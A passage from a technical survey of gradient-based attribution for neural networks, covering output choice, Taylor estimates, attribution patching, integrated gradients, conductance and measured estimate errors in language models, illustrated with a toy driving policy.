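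*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a full-size image classifier, using gradients at an internal layer. Lerma and Lucas alter the network so that its probabilities stay the same but its logit heatmaps highlight the upper left corner whatever the class. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities don't change. They argue that ordinary training could also produce two networks with matching probabilities and very different logit gradients, but they don't report a case.

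Heimersheim and Nanda are less critical of single logits, which they call somewhat unprincipled but usually workable. They suggest centering the logits so that their average is zero, which removes any shift common to all of them. In each of the three versions of the weight-10 policy, the centered logit for braking has a gradient of 5, half that of the logit difference.

### Choosing a comparison

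With more than two actions, a logit difference depends on which action is used for comparison. In the example with swerving, the neuron raised the logits for braking, swerving and continuing at rates of 3, 5 and 0. The gradient of braking minus continuing is 3, and the gradient of braking minus swerving is −2. Both are correct, because the neuron helps explain why the car braked instead of continuing, but it made braking less likely relative to swerving.

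Wang and Wang consider three ways to bring in the alternatives. One subtracts the average of all the other logits, which changes little when there are hundreds of classes, since each gets a tiny weight. Another subtracts only the runner-up's logit, so it misses a strong third candidate. Their own proposal weights each alternative by its share of the remaining probability, α_b = π_b / (1 − π_a). They show that this is equivalent to differentiating the probability, because the softmax formula can also take the form

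∂π_a/∂h = π_a(1 − π_a) (∂z_a/∂h − Σ_(b≠a) α_b ∂z_b/∂h).

They tested these options on nine image classifiers by nudging each pixel in the direction its gradient indicated. Following the weighted gradient raised the correct label's probability and the classifier's accuracy the most. Changes in the logit did not track changes in probability or accuracy. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) corrected an error in the published equations and repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. They confirmed that the weighted and runner-up versions raise probability and accuracy, while the plain logit and the average contrast raise the logit.

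Another of Wang and Wang's experiments used gradients at an internal layer. They took photographs of birds for which the classifier gave substantial probability to two species, kept only the regions that a heatmap marked as favoring the less likely species, and blurred the rest. Before the blurring, that species had 29% of the top two species' combined probability. Its share rose to 41% with a heatmap computed from its logit and to 78% with one computed from its probability. Eriksson and colleagues got 46% with the logit and 76% with the probability. The logit heatmaps had mostly marked features that both species share.

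Logits can still be the better choice when the aim is to find the object in the picture. Wang and Wang found that logits locate it better than probabilities do, and *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the same. The benchmark also found that gradient methods performed markedly differently on the two outputs, and that attribution methods generally don't distinguish clearly between them.

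The log odds of an action, log(π_a / (1 − π_a)), measure its probability relative to that of all the alternatives together. Their gradient is the expression in brackets in the last formula, so it has Wang and Wang's weights but not the factor π_a(1 − π_a). With two actions, the log odds equal the logit difference. When the probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%, the probability and its logarithm each increase by only about 0.01, but the log odds rise from 4.6 to 13.8. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used log odds to rank the components that stop the language model Llama 2 from giving a forbidden answer.

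Log odds are also convenient in chess, where a policy may have dozens of legal moves and no obvious alternative to compare the best move with. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, patched the activations for single squares of the board in the policy network of the chess engine Leela. Patching one important square lowered the log odds of the best move by 1.88 on average. This would take a probability of 50% to 13%, but 99% only to 94%. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the same measure to puzzles in which the network doesn't choose the correct move. The measure still works because the network gives that move some probability, which an intervention can reduce.

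A researcher who doesn't want to single out an action can use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the whole set of probabilities has moved from the original one. This works for measuring the effect of an intervention. For example, setting h to 0 in the weight-10 policy gives a divergence of 4.9. But differentiating the divergence in the original run doesn't work, as *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains. The divergence is zero there and can't be negative, so it is at a minimum and its gradient with respect to every neuron is zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a variant that uses the KL divergence with integrated gradients, which also include gradients at points away from the original run.

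### When a comparison hides the neuron

The difference between two logits leaves out any effect that is the same on both, and Zhang and Nanda count this as an advantage. For example, an attention head that raises the logits of all names equally helps the model to produce a name but not to choose Mary over John. That head doesn't change the difference between the two names' logits, but it may change Mary's probability.

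For other questions, ignoring such a component would be a mistake. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a small language-model-style network to solve Sudoku puzzles. Its policy chooses among 729 placements, one for each combination of cell and digit. In the last layer, they found 91 neurons that each become active when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Such a neuron raises the logits of all nine digits in its cell almost equally. By then, earlier layers have nearly always ranked the right digit first within the cell, and the neuron makes the policy fill that cell.

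They tested this on 1,000 boards with two such cells. On each board, they took the neuron for the cell the policy was about to fill and set it to its average activation. (A few cells have two such neurons; for those, they ablated both.) The logit of the correct placement in that cell fell by 11.4, and its probability fell by 0.59. The logit of the correct placement in the other cell rose by only 0.66, but that placement gained most of the lost probability.

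The gradient of the logit difference between the right digit and a wrong digit in the same cell would give this neuron a score near zero, because the neuron raises both logits. The gradient of the logit difference between the correct placements in the two cells would give it a high score. The probability of the placement in the other cell would have a negative gradient, although the neuron has little effect on that placement's logit. The right choice of output depends on whether the question is about the digit or the cell.

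A logit difference can also change simply because a patch damages the model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that in a denoising experiment, the run that receives the patch usually favors the wrong answer strongly. Damage that evens out the model's probabilities lowers the wrong answer's logit, which looks like a partial recovery of the right answer. They advise checking the logit or log-probability of each answer separately and computing several measures, since the extra ones take little compute once the model has run.

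### Continuous actions and value estimates

A policy that steers a car or moves a robot arm often chooses a number rather than an item from a list. Typically it outputs the mean μ and the spread σ of a bell curve, and samples the action from that curve. The closest equivalent of an action's log-probability is the logarithm of the curve's height at the action a. If the neuron affects only the mean, the gradient of this logarithm is

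((a − μ) / σ²) ∂μ/∂h.

Suppose the mean steering angle is 10h degrees, the spread is 2 degrees, and h = 1. If the car steers at 10 degrees, the gradient is zero because the probability curve is flat at its peak. If it samples 12 degrees, the gradient is 5, and if it samples 8 degrees, the gradient is −5. The gradient depends on which angle is sampled, even though the neuron controls the steering. Differentiating the mean gives 10 degrees per unit of h, whatever the sample. A neuron that makes the steering more or less variable would have a nonzero gradient for the spread.

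Many agents also output a value, an estimate of the reward they can expect from the current situation. The value is a single number that doesn't pass through softmax, so its gradient has no p(1 − p) factor and the problem of shared shifts doesn't arise. But this gradient measures a neuron's effect on the agent's reward estimate, which can differ from its effect on the choice of action. A neuron that detects heavy rain, for example, might lower the value without changing the probability of braking. Some agents instead estimate a separate value for each action and take the action with the highest value. Adding the same amount to all of these values doesn't change the choice, so to explain the choice a researcher should take the gradient of the difference between two of them.

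## From slope to size of effect

A gradient is a rate, such as a rise of 4 in the logit difference per unit of activation. To estimate an effect, a researcher has to multiply that rate by a change in activation. The product usually predicts the effects of interventions much better than the gradient alone, and calculating it takes almost no extra computation. The estimate is still inaccurate when the gradient changes over that range of activation. Averaging the gradient along a path deals with this problem, but it takes more computation, and the result depends on the path.

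### Neurons have no natural unit

Rescaling a neuron changes its gradient even though the policy behaves exactly as before. For example, if we divide the obstacle neuron's activation by 10 and multiply its outgoing weight by 10, the gradient of the logit difference z grows from 4 to 40.

This rescaling works for any rectifier neuron, because multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Rescaling can give any neuron with a nonzero gradient the largest gradient in its layer without changing what the network computes. A ranking by gradient alone therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units.

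The gradient times the change in activation doesn't depend on the activation's scale. Between a clear road and an obstacle, the original neuron's activation changes by 1 and the rescaled neuron's by 0.1, so the products, 4 × 1 and 40 × 0.1, both equal 4. In general, dividing an activation by c multiplies its gradient by c and divides its change by c.

Multiplying the gradient by the activation itself also cancels the scale, but the result then depends on where zero is, which is arbitrary. For the neuron that is at 5 on a clear road and rises to 6 near an obstacle, the gradient is 4, so the gradient times the activation is 24, while the gradient times the change is 4.

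### A straight-line estimate of an intervention

Let f(h) be the output as a function of one neuron's activation, with everything upstream and the rest of the layer held fixed. Setting the activation to a new value h̃ has the effect f(h̃) − f(h). If f is smooth, Taylor's theorem splits this effect into two terms,

f(h̃) − f(h) = f′(h)(h̃ − h) + ½ f″(c)(h̃ − h)²,

where c is some value between h and h̃. The first term is the gradient times the change in activation. The second is the error from leaving out the curvature, and it grows roughly with the square of the change. In the driving policy, moving h from 1 to 0.9 makes the estimated change in the braking probability wrong by 0.007. Moving it to 0.8 makes the error 0.028, about four times as large. Moving it all the way to 0 makes the error 0.34. For the logit difference, which is linear in h, there is no error.

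Balduzzi and Ghifary show that the output of a network of rectifiers, which has kinks instead of smooth curves, equals a neuron's activation times its influence, plus the contribution of all the active paths that avoid the neuron. The gradient times the activation is therefore exactly the part of the output that passes through the neuron. Setting the neuron to zero removes that amount, provided that no later rectifier switches on or off as a result.

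### Attentional strength and pruning

In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky used this estimate to decide which units they could remove from a trained network. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with the unit. Computing this directly takes a pass through the whole training set for every unit. To avoid that, they gave each unit an "attentional strength" α, which multiplies its output. The unit works normally at α = 1 and has no influence on the rest of the network at α = 0. The relevance is then E(α = 0) − E(α = 1), which they approximated by −∂E/∂α at α = 1. By the chain rule, ∂E/∂α at α = 1 equals the activation times the error's gradient with respect to the activation, so their approximation is the Taylor estimate of zero ablation.

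They also had to change the error function. They trained their networks on the squared error, (t − o)² for a target t and an output o. Its slope with respect to the output is proportional to the remaining error, so the slope shrinks toward zero as the network learns the task. To measure relevance, they switched to the absolute error, |t − o|, whose slope doesn't shrink.

One of their examples shows why this was necessary. A network with two hidden units learned to switch its output on when inputs A and B were both on and, as an exception, when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit handled the rule, which accounts for 15 of the 16 possible cases, and the other handled the exception. With the absolute error, their relevances were 1.49 and 0.17. With the squared error, they were 0.029 and 0.033, which ranked the exception's unit higher. The network learned the exception last, so that case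 had the largest remaining error and dominated the squared error. A confident policy's softmax probability causes the same problem, and the remedy is again to differentiate a different output.

Even with the absolute error, the estimate ranked the inputs correctly but got the size of the effect wrong. In another network, the output always matched input A and was less closely related to the other three. Removing A raised the error by 5.36, while removing any of the others hardly changed it. The derivative was also much larger for A than for the others, but it was only 0.46, less than a tenth of the true effect. This is probably because the network's units used S-shaped functions, which flatten out when a unit is strongly on or off.

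Later research on pruning, which shrinks networks by deleting parts of them, used both terms of the Taylor expansion. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019) describes how early methods used the second-order term to choose which parameters to delete, and later ones used the first-order term to remove whole units. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) scores each unit by its activation times the gradient of the training loss. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) found that Taylor scores correlated very highly with the ranking from removing neurons. Adding the second-order term improved the correlation, but the paper used only the first-order term for its largest networks because computing it alone was much faster and took less memory. Scores computed once at the start did much worse than scores recomputed after each round of pruning, which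 suggests that removing some neurons changes how much the others matter.

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) uses the same product to find circuits in image classifiers. Like the earlier pruning methods, it takes the absolute value, because the aim is to remove whatever matters least. A researcher explaining a decision should keep the sign, because it distinguishes neurons that favored the action from those that opposed it.

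### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, applied the estimate to activation patching in language models. The method compares two runs of the model, on a "clean" prompt and a "corrupted" one that differs in a key detail. The estimated effect of copying a neuron's clean activation into the corrupted run is

(h_clean − h_corrupted) × ∂f/∂h, with the gradient taken in the corrupted run.

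This takes one forward pass on each prompt to record the activations and one backward pass on the corrupted prompt. Each neuron then takes only a subtraction and a multiplication. If the reference value is zero or an average stored in advance, only one of the forward passes is needed.

Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much compute as four forward passes. In GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers, patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much compute as the estimate. Patching every neuron at every position would take about 31 million passes. Nanda calls such comparisons somewhat unfair, because a researcher could patch large groups first and split up only the important ones.

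The estimates for the neurons in one layer add up to the estimate for replacing the whole layer. Estimates from different layers shouldn't be added, because an early neuron's effect may pass through a later one, and the sum would count it twice. Nanda found the approximation decent for small components, such as single attention heads, and bad for large ones. He recommends it for finding candidates, which researchers can then check by actual patching. A low score for an important component is then worse than a high score for an unimportant one, because patching the candidates would reveal only the second mistake.

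### Matching the reference value to the intervention

An estimate needs a reference value, and the choice of reference determines what the score measures. With zero as the reference, a neuron that is always strongly active can score highly even if its activation never varies. Mozer and Smolensky point out that a constant bias could replace such a unit, and its score is zero if the reference is its mean activation. The reference can also be the neuron's activation on a contrasting input. Suppose a neuron tracks whether the car is moving, and the policy never brakes without it. If the car is moving both on the clear road and near the obstacle, the neuron's activation is the same in both cases, so its score is zero. That is the correct score for explaining why the car braked near the obstacle and not on the clear road, but the policy still needs the neuron to brake.

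In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured how much it matters to match the reference to the intervention, using flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's motion vision. The anatomy of real flies determines which of the model's 64 cell types connect to each other, and its developers trained the strengths of the 604 kinds of connection so that the model could estimate motion in a film. In ten trained versions of the model, Dhawan replaced the signal through each of the 604 connections in turn and measured how the output changed. Dhawan estimated each change by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the connection's original signal and its replacement. The arithmetic is the same for neurons.

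Dhawan tried three replacements: zero, an average taken from films of movement in other directions, and the signal from a contrasting film. Dhawan studied the model's responses to an ordinary moving pattern and to a flickering pattern that the model registers as moving backward. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects, and how many of the 20 connections with the largest actual effects were also among the 20 with the largest estimated effects.

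| Reference in the estimate | Actual replacement | Correlation, ordinary motion | Correlation, reversed motion | Top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.90 | 0.89 | 10.0 |
| Zero | Average | 0.19 | 0.06 | 9.7 |
| Average | Average | 0.88 | 0.86 | 13.1 |
| Zero | Contrasting film | 0.28 | −0.03 | 9.6 |
| Contrasting film | Contrasting film | 0.81 | 0.76 | 11.4 |

Estimates built for zero ablation predicted its effects well but were almost unrelated to the effects of substituting an average. Using that average as the reference restored the agreement. Even among the connections with the largest actual effects, matching the reference raised the correlation from 0.13 to 0.78. Mismatched estimates still helped find important connections, identifying about half of the top 20, but their sizes and detailed order were mostly uninformative.

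Dhawan also found that if the average comes from the same film as the test, the replacement signal still contains information about that film. When a search for small circuits used such averages, it reached its target in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only 3 of those 16 circuits contained any route from the model's light sensors to its output, so in the other 13 the information about the film must have come from the replacement signals.

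The study covers a single architecture, and in six of the ten models the reversed response was at most about 2% as strong as the ordinary one. But the effect of matching appears in both responses and is too large for these limitations to explain.

### Saturation inside the network

Even a perfectly matched estimate fails if the gradient is zero, as it was when a later layer capped the obstacle signal. A rectifier can have the same effect. Consider a policy with

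z = 10(1 − ReLU(1 − h)) − 5,

where ReLU is the rectifier. The term ReLU(1 − h) acts as a later "road is clear" neuron, which the obstacle neuron switches off. When a very close obstacle gives h = 2, a small change in h leaves the clear-road neuron off, so the gradient of z is exactly zero. But setting h to 0 turns the clear-road neuron on, which lowers z from 5 to −5 and reverses the decision.

The corrections so far don't help. The flat region lies between the neuron and the logits, so no choice of output avoids it. Multiplying by the change in activation still gives 0 × (−2) = 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the same function, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to argue against gradients as a measure of importance. They require that if two inputs differ in only one variable and give different outputs, that variable gets a nonzero score.

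The estimate also depends on which run supplies the gradient. At h = 0 the gradient of z is 10, so attribution patching from the obstacle run into the clear-road run predicts a rise of 10 × 2 = 20. The actual rise is 10. For the opposite patch, which uses the gradient from the obstacle run, the predicted change is 0. The average of the two estimates is right only because the kink is halfway between the two values of h. If h were 4 in the obstacle run instead of 2, the estimates would be 40 and 0, which average 20, but the true change would still be 10.

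Multiplying the gradient by the change in activation can also overestimate the effect. If z = 10 × ReLU(h − 1) − 5 and h = 1.1, the gradient is 10, so the estimate for setting h to 0 is −11. The actual change is −1, because h is only 0.1 above the ReLU's threshold. *How Important Is a Neuron?* raises this objection to multiplying the gradient by the activation. However, the neuron in its example is just below the threshold, where the gradient is zero and the problem doesn't arise.

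### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, replaces the gradient at one point with its average along a straight line from the reference value to the actual value. For a single neuron with reference value h′, the score is

(h − h′) × ∫₀¹ f′(h′ + α(h − h′)) dα.

In the saturated policy, with h = 2 and h′ = 0, the gradient of z is 10 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. Its average is 5, and multiplying by the change of 2 in h gives 10, the full difference between z = 5 with the obstacle and z = −5 without it. For the braking probability in the original policy, the gradient is 0.42 at both ends of the path and 1 in the middle, and its average of 0.76 also matches the true effect.

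This happens because integrating a function's slope always gives the change in the function. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by adding up the gradients at a finite number of points. In the saturated policy, the midpoints of four equal steps (h = 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75) are enough to give exactly 10. For deep networks, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated the integral to within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise checking that the scores add up to the total change in the output, and adding steps if they don't.

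For one neuron, however, integrated gradients is unnecessary. Setting h to h′ and running the rest of the network gives the same answer exactly, with one forward pass instead of dozens of forward and backward passes. Integrated gradients saves work only when it moves many neurons along the path together, so that the same passes score all of them. Each score is then a neuron's share of the effect of changing all of them, not an estimate of the effect of changing that neuron alone. The scores add up to the total effect, a property called completeness.

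The difference shows in the earlier policy, which brakes only if both its obstacle neuron and its lane neuron are active. Let its output be h₁h₂, with both neurons at 1. Multiplying the gradient by the change correctly gives a drop of 1 for setting either neuron to 0. These two drops add up to 2, but setting both neurons to 0 lowers the output by only 1. Integrated gradients, taken along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), gives each neuron ½. These scores add up to the correct total of 1, but each is half the effect of setting that neuron alone to 0.

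Sarpong and Commey (2026) use this function in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* to show how much each neuron's credit depends on the reference. If the path starts at (1, 0) instead, the first neuron's value never changes, so the second gets all the credit. They regard both results as valid answers to different questions.

### Internal influence and conductance

To apply a path method to hidden neurons, researchers usually choose the path at the input. They start from a reference observation, such as a black image, and gradually blend it into the actual one. As the position on the path, α, goes from 0 to 1, each hidden neuron's activation moves too, along with the gradient of the output with respect to it. Two measures summarize what happens:

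- internal influence = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h) dα
- conductance = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h)(dh/dα) dα

Internal influence is the average gradient, while conductance weights each gradient by how fast the neuron's activation is changing at that point. In the saturated policy, suppose h rises steadily from 0 to 2 as the image appears. The gradient of z is 10 for the first half of the path and 0 afterward, so the internal influence is 5. The activation changes at a rate of 2, so the conductance is 10, the full change in z. If we divide the neuron's activation by 10 and multiply its outgoing weight by 10, the internal influence rises to 50, but the conductance stays at 10. Internal influence is therefore nonzero despite the saturation, but it still depends on the neuron's units.

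The two measures can also have opposite signs. The clear-road neuron in the same policy has a gradient of −10 throughout, so its internal influence is −10. Its activation falls from 1 to 0 as the obstacle appears, so its conductance is +10. Internal influence is negative because more activity in this neuron would make braking less likely. The neuron's activity fell, which made braking more likely, so its conductance is positive. *How Important Is a Neuron?*, which introduced conductance, calls the sign of internal influence incorrect in a similar example.

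*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, which introduced internal influence, disputes this. It distinguishes attribution, the amount of the output due to a neuron, from influence, the output's sensitivity to the neuron, and argues that influence need not satisfy completeness. The paper proves that its measure is the only one that satisfies a set of axioms. One axiom requires an input's influence on a linear function to equal its coefficient, which makes the measure depend on units because rescaling an input changes its coefficient. Another requires the measure to depend only on how the network behaves on the chosen distribution of inputs. The paper argues that integrated gradients doesn't guarantee this, because the blended images on its path may be unlike anything in the data.

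Internal influence can still be used to identify useful neurons within a layer. In one experiment from the same paper, the researchers kept only the units with the strongest positive or negative influence on an image class, then measured the share of that class's images that the reduced network recognized. For chainsaws, the full network recognized 14% and the reduced network 71%, with no false alarms. Selecting units by activation instead gave 21%.

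Conductance was slow to compute at first because its original formula needs the slope of every hidden neuron with respect to every input. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) suggests that this is slow because standard software is built to differentiate a single output with respect to many inputs. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) used the chain rule to combine the slopes for all the inputs into dh/dα, the rate at which the neuron's activation changes along the path. A program can get that rate from the difference between the neuron's activations at neighboring points on the path. Their result also shows that conductance is integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer, along the path its activations follow.

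### Agreement with ablation

*How Important Is a Neuron?* compared four measures with ablation in two networks, one that classifies images and one that classifies the sentiment of movie reviews. The researchers removed one filter (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places) at a time and recorded the drop in the predicted label's score. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the drop, averaged over 100 inputs per network.

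| Measure | Image classifier | Sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Gradient times activation, the simplest product, performed best, ahead of conductance, the method the paper proposed. The paper warns that the comparison is biased toward gradient times activation, because removing filters one at a time is much like computing a gradient with a large step. Another reason to expect this result is that removing a filter sets it to zero, the reference value in gradient times activation, while conductance compares the filter with its value on a black image or an empty text.

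Whether this counts as a bias depends on what the researcher wants to know. Removing one neuron at a time is the right test for the effect of silencing a single neuron, and gradient times activation passed it. The high correlations also suggest that saturation was rarely severe for single filters in these two networks. But removing single filters does not show how a whole layer produced the output, as the policy with two necessary neurons demonstrates.

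Conductance also did better in the paper's other tests. Removing filters in order of conductance changed the image classifier's answer after 3.7 filters on average. Removing the top ten by internal influence changed it for only 5 of 100 images. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on a few filters selected by each method. With five filters, accuracy was 69% for conductance, 57% for gradient times activation and 49% for internal influence. With twenty filters, the gap between the first two was smaller, at 88% and 84%. However, this last test shows which filters carry information about the class, not how much the original network relies on them.

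Shrikumar and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, set them all to those values at once, and compared the actual change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. Both the reference and the joint replacement should have suited integrated gradients, but its average error in the second layer was 255.5, against 255.3 for the gradient times the change. The errors were also nearly equal in the first layer. Integrated gradients took 564 seconds with ten steps, while the gradient times the change took 14. They still advise against relying on the gradient times the change in general, because of saturation.

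DeepLIFT had the lowest error in that layer, 145.7, and took 15 seconds. It passes differences from the reference, instead of slopes, backward through the network. In the saturated policy, it would divide the change of 10 in z by the change of 2 in h, so the flat region wouldn't distort its result. Its drawback is that it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

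In the fly model, integrated gradients did worse than the simple product even when both had the right reference. With an average as the replacement, integrated gradients correlated with the actual effects at 0.57 and 0.39, compared with 0.88 and 0.86 for the product. Dhawan points out that the path used by integrated gradients scaled all 604 connections together, while the experiment replaced them one at a time, so the two measured different changes.

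### What the path leaves open

Integrated gradients moves all the neurons together along a straight line, and moving them one at a time instead can change their scores. In the policy with output h₁h₂, suppose the path first raises the obstacle neuron from 0 to 1, and then the lane neuron. The output stays at 0 during the first stage, so the lane neuron gets all the credit. Reversing the order gives all the credit to the obstacle neuron. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest path, and prove that it is the only one that always gives equal scores to two variables that play identical roles and have equal values.

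Averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input doesn't settle every case. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" considers the function min(x₁, x₂), with a reference of (0, 0) and actual values of 1 and 3. Along the line, x₁ is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit. Changing the variables one at a time and averaging over the two possible orders gives each variable half. The paper concedes that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

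For hidden neurons, there is also a choice between a straight path at the input and one in the hidden layer, because a straight line at the input is usually a curve in the hidden layer. Suppose that as an image fades in from black, the obstacle neuron's activation equals the brightness, α, which runs from 0 to 1, and the lane neuron's equals α². With output h₁h₂, the conductances are ⅓ for the obstacle neuron and ⅔ for the lane neuron. A straight line between the same two states of the hidden layer gives each neuron ½. Both neurons start at 0 and end at 1, and removing either one has the same effect, so the difference in conductance comes entirely from how they respond to partly faded images that the car never sees. The scores add up to the total on every path, so checking their sum can't show which path is better.

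## Measured errors of the gradient estimate in language models

Several groups have checked attribution patching's estimates in language models by running the actual interventions. The estimates usually identify most of the important components but miss a few, and they are less reliable about the size of an effect. Some of the errors have known causes and can be corrected with little extra computation. For others, the quickest fix is to patch the component and measure the effect.

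### Useful rankings from a weak correlation

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* made an early comparison of estimated and actual effects for edges, each of which carries one component's output to a later component. In a small language model that completes the documentation of Python functions, the R² between the two was 0.27, meaning that a linear fit to the estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the actual effects.

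The fitted line had a slope of 0.531. The paper interprets this as showing that the estimates were about twice too large, but the slope is weak evidence of a general overestimate because scatter alone also flattens a fitted line. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and a least-squares slope so close to the correlation means that the two sets of scores had about the same spread. The evidence of overestimation is stronger for the few edges with the largest discrepancies. In the paper's test of these edges, as their activations moved gradually from the clean value to the corrupted one, the output changed quickly at first and then leveled off, so the initial slope overestimated the total change.

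Nevertheless, the same kind of estimate was good at recovering circuits that other researchers had already identified. In the paper, ranking edges by the size of the estimate and keeping the top ones separated the circuit's edges from the rest better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. ACDC is an automated search that tests edges by actually patching them.

Both results can hold because finding a circuit only requires its edges to score higher than the others. Suppose 4 of 100 edges have an effect of 1 and the rest have none. If the estimates for those four are 1, 1, 1 and 10, and the other estimates are 0, the ranking puts all four first but R² is only 0.40. The benchmark also measured agreement with the earlier circuits, which may contain mistakes, rather than with patching. On the documentation task, running ACDC on just the edges kept after the gradient ranking worked better than the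 ranking alone.

### Saturated attention and canceling paths

Patching every neuron activation individually is infeasible in a large model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens, because each neuron has a separate activation at each token. Patching them one at a time would take 2.7 billion forward passes for a single pair of prompts.

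They instead compute the gradient estimates first, then patch components in order, starting with the largest estimate. This exposes each false positive with one forward pass, but it does not expose false negatives, which are components with large effects and tiny estimates. The paper identifies two common causes of false negatives.

The first is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can draw on, and softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. With two tokens, the weight on the first is 0.998 if its score is 6 higher than the other's. Suppose patching the first token's key changes this difference from 6 to −2. The weight falls by 0.88, to 0.12, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a drop of only 0.02. If the logit difference between two answers rises by 5 per unit of attention weight, the estimated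 effect is −0.1 and the actual effect is −4.4.

The fix recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key, then multiplies the exact change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the example, this gives −4.4. The gradient now approximates only the computation after the attention weights. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes. On a factual prompt in Pythia-12B, this fix accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives among attention components.

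The second cause is cancellation. A neuron can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can nearly cancel. For example, a patch might change the output by +10 directly and by −9 through one later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

GradDrop, the proposed remedy, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect path gives 10, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The neuron's score is therefore 11/11 = 1. This matches the true effect only by coincidence, but the neuron no longer ranks near the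 bottom. GradDrop discards the sign of the effect and needs an extra backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results.

Cancellation between direct and indirect effects could explain two of the three most significant false negatives that GradDrop corrected, where the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect. It can't explain the third, because that neuron had no direct effect. Any cancellation there must have been among the neuron's indirect paths.

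Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the forward passes needed to find and verify the most important components. Plain attribution patching beat the alternatives, which included patching components in random order or in groups. The two fixes helped further, although the remaining false negatives were a small minority. The estimates were only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text. Averaging over many pairs of prompts made GradDrop less useful, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair. The study evaluated only rankings and didn't measure how closely the sizes of the estimates matched the actual effects.

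They also offer a way to bound the effects the ranking could have missed. They patch random groups of the remaining components and, for each component, compare the average effect of the groups that include it with that of the groups that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, for instance at 99% confidence, on the effect of any component outside the top 1,024. The method assumes that component effects roughly add up, so the limit is less trustworthy where components compensate for one another.

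### Estimating the error itself

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use a second derivative to estimate how wrong the gradient is. Let a be a component's activation, which is a list of numbers if the component is an attention head. Let δ be the change that a patch makes to it, and M the output. Taylor's theorem gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

The first term is attribution patching's estimate. The Hessian H is the matrix of M's second derivatives, so δᵀHδ measures how fast the slope changes in the direction of the patch. The remainder Φ(δ) is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L bounds how fast the Hessian changes between a and a + δ. Halving δ cuts the second term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth.

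The full Hessian H of a large model is too big to compute, but this correction uses only its product with δ, Hδ. A program can get Hδ by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with δ, and differentiating the result. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching.

The correction's main weakness is that it can overshoot, as it does in the driving policy. When h goes from 1 to 0, the gradient predicts that the braking probability will change by −0.42. The second term adds −0.64, for a total of −1.06. The actual change is −0.76, so the gradient alone underestimates the drop by 0.34 and the corrected estimate overestimates it by 0.30.

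The multi-step version is more accurate because it splits the change into smaller, equal steps and recomputes the gradient and the second derivative at the start of each one. With two steps the estimate is −0.87, and with five it is −0.78. In general, the upper limit on the error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps.

### Errors by model and task

Zhang and Wang compared these estimates with actual patching of attention heads on the name-completion task, a fact-recall task, and prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible next token is greater than 32. They took the five heads with the largest actual effects and divided the average error by the range of the actual effects.

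| Task | Model | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
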